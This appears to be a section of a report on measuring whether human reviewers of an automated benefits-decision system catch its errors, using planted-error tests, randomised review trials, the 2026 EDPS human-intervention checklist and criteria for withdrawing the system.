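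Scoring one person reliably takes a lot of data. *Reliability* is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger found adequate reliability for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage, and recommended pooling data and using a large, representative library of images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided officers missed more than a tenth of them. If a low score has consequences for the officer, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the standard formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 false threats, and reaching 0.9 would take roughly 390.

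The benefits office tests each of its five reviewers with ten planted errors a month. If the figures for baggage screeners applied to caseworkers, the office would need ten months to reach 100 planted errors per reviewer and more than three years to reach the highest standard. It can therefore use the test to judge the arrangement as a whole, but not to decide after one month which reviewer should lose a bonus.

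The images also have flaws. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 of them. The officers considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Officers at that airport found 88% of false threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would find. An officer could also learn to look for signs of a projection rather than for weapons. Somebody has to check the images to prevent such problems. According to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the contractor QinetiQ does this in the UK on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport ministry.

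It is less clear whether false threats make officers better at finding real ones. QinetiQ lists motivation and vigilance among the benefits, but it sells the service. Maguire and Dunn wrote an American test plan to find out whether false threat images improve and maintain detection. The study by Buser and colleagues can't settle the question because every officer in it saw false threats.

The data have been useful for setting workloads. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security work, describes a study in which officers with a high workload found fewer false threats after only ten minutes. The drop was 2% at first and then accelerated. Checking X-rays is more monotonous than reading benefit files, so the office can't adopt the ten-minute figure, but it can check its own results for the same pattern.

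### Comparing decisions with and without review

A catch rate doesn't show whether claimants end up better off. The simplest comparison is for an investigator to establish the truth for a random sample of files, then count how often the system's output was wrong and how often the reviewer's decision was wrong. If the system was wrong in 60 of 200 files and the reviewer in 37, review removed a net 23 errors.

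This misses the effects of review that don't appear in the file, such as delays, debts and complaints. To measure those, the office could choose at random which flags get reviewed, then compare what happens to the claimants in each group. Comparing claimants before and after the office introduced reviewers is less reliable, because the cases or the economy may have changed in the meantime. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed flags without random assignment is also less reliable, because the office sends the riskiest flags to reviewers.

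When an office has too few staff to review every flag, it can test whether review works by assigning extra reviews at random. This is fairer than withdrawing reviews from people who might wrongly lose their income, which would be hard to defend. Suppose 1,000 flags fall just below the cut-off for review, 10% of them are wrong, and the office hires a sixth caseworker who has time to review half. If the office draws lots to choose those 500, nobody loses a review they would otherwise have had. If the caseworker catches half the errors, about 25 payments would wrongly stop in the reviewed half and 50 in the other, a difference of 5 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 8. The office would also count how many correct flags the caseworker cancelled and measure how long people in each half went without money, then repay everyone whose payments it had wrongly stopped.

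Trials that randomly assign whether a person reviews real official decisions seem to be rare. MASAI and most of the experiments described earlier varied the AI's help rather than the human review. Part of the reason, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, is that such tests need people trained in running studies, results from one setting may not apply in another, and nobody knows how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff.

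Appeals cost the office nothing extra, but they miss most errors. Suppose 500 wrong flags survive review, a tenth of those people appeal and 80% of them win. The office then has 40 successful appeals among the 9,050 flags its reviewers let stand, which suggests an error rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 5.5%. The office also can't learn about false overrides from appeals, since nobody appeals against keeping money they weren't owed. Appeals are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes the system makes. If several people win because of duplicate wage filings, the office should fix the data for everyone, as DLA Piper recommends, and not just repay those who complained.

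### The 2026 checklist

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published a self-assessment for EU institutions, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Part of it applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and part to systems with operators who can override or suspend them. Its items differ greatly in how much they reveal about whether the supervision works:

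| Item | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Regular injected anomalies, with the accuracy and speed of each response recorded | The catch rate, if the errors are realistic and there are enough of them |
| An error detection rate that managers review | The catch rate, if somebody knows how many errors there were |
| Periodic tests of operators without the system | Whether they can still decide cases themselves |
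| Agreement rates between operators | Whether they are consistent, but not whether they are right |
| Analysis of sampled decision logs, for example 10% | Missed errors, but only if somebody investigates the cases again |
| A record of every override | How often operators disagree with the system, but not whether they should have |
| A maximum workload for each shift | That there is a limit, but not that it is low enough |
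| Written roles, training and permission to override | That the organisation has prepared for supervision |

Only the first two items measure effectiveness directly. Tests without the system and agreement rates measure parts of it. The others document a procedure or a working condition unless the office does more. For example, a 10% sample of the office's logs is 1,000 cases a month. Reading the file and calling the employer would take about 35 minutes per case, or 583 hours a month, which is nearly all the time its five reviewers have. An auditor who only confirms that each log is complete could finish much sooner but wouldn't find any duplicate filings.

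The EDPS also asks institutions to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions, but it doesn't explain how to do this and sets no minimum for any of the rates. An office could tick the box for injecting errors even if its reviewers caught only a tenth of them. The EDPS presents the list as a way to find gaps, not as a formal test of compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that people using checklists can assume compliance without ensuring that oversight is effective. They suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. For a system that can stop people's payments, it would be safer to run the test even if every box is ticked.

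### When to change or stop the arrangement

The office should decide before a test what it will do about a bad result, because afterwards people can make almost any catch rate sound acceptable. If the test puts the catch rate between 43% and 57% and the office has set a minimum of 60%, the whole range is too low and the office has to act. If the minimum is 55%, the true rate could be above or below it, so the office should plant more errors.

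If reviewers catch more errors when they have more time per case, they need fewer cases. The office can test this by comparing the share of planted errors they catch at the start and end of the day, or by halving the workload of some reviewers chosen at random. Suppose the riskiest 2,600 flags include 780 wrong ones, and reviewers catch 50% of them, or 390. If the office cuts the queue to the riskiest 2,000 flags, which include 700 wrong ones, and the extra time raises the catch rate to 65%, reviewers catch 455.

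If extra time makes no difference, the reviewers probably lack information or skill, and the office should look at which records they can open and what training they have had. If they recognise errors well but hesitate to cancel outputs, it should look at how managers treat overrides. A different arrangement makes sense when these remedies fail, or when reviewers do more harm by overriding correct outputs than they prevent by correcting errors. Where the system's errors are serious and reviewers can't find them, the office has to limit what an output can do rather than let the system act alone. For example, an output could trigger a letter asking for a payslip instead of stopping a payment.

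*Withdrawal* depends on what would happen without the system. Suppose caseworkers working by hand would wrongly stop 200 payments a month and miss 3,000 overpayments. With the system and full review, the office wrongly stops 500 and lets 450 overpayments continue:

| | Harm at 5 to 1 | Harm at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| System with review | 2,950 | 10,450 |
| Caseworkers by hand | 4,000 | 7,000 |

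The system is worth keeping at 5 to 1, but at 20 to 1 the office should switch it off until it makes fewer mistakes. Some results justify withdrawing it whatever the total, such as errors that fall mainly on one group and that neither reviewers nor the people affected can correct.

The EDPS is stricter. It says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks. It gives no figure for "frequent", but a system that is wrong 1,000 times a month probably qualifies, especially when a simple check for duplicate filings would remove 300 of those errors. The EDPS had earlier used IBM's Watson for Oncology as a warning. The software sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and its providers counted on doctors to notice. Many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding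 of the software to challenge it.

A full test takes months, so somebody must be able to stop the system sooner. The checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. In the benefits office, a caseworker who finds the same new error in three files in one morning could suspend all of that day's decisions to stop payments. The payments would continue while someone worked out how many other files had the same fault.
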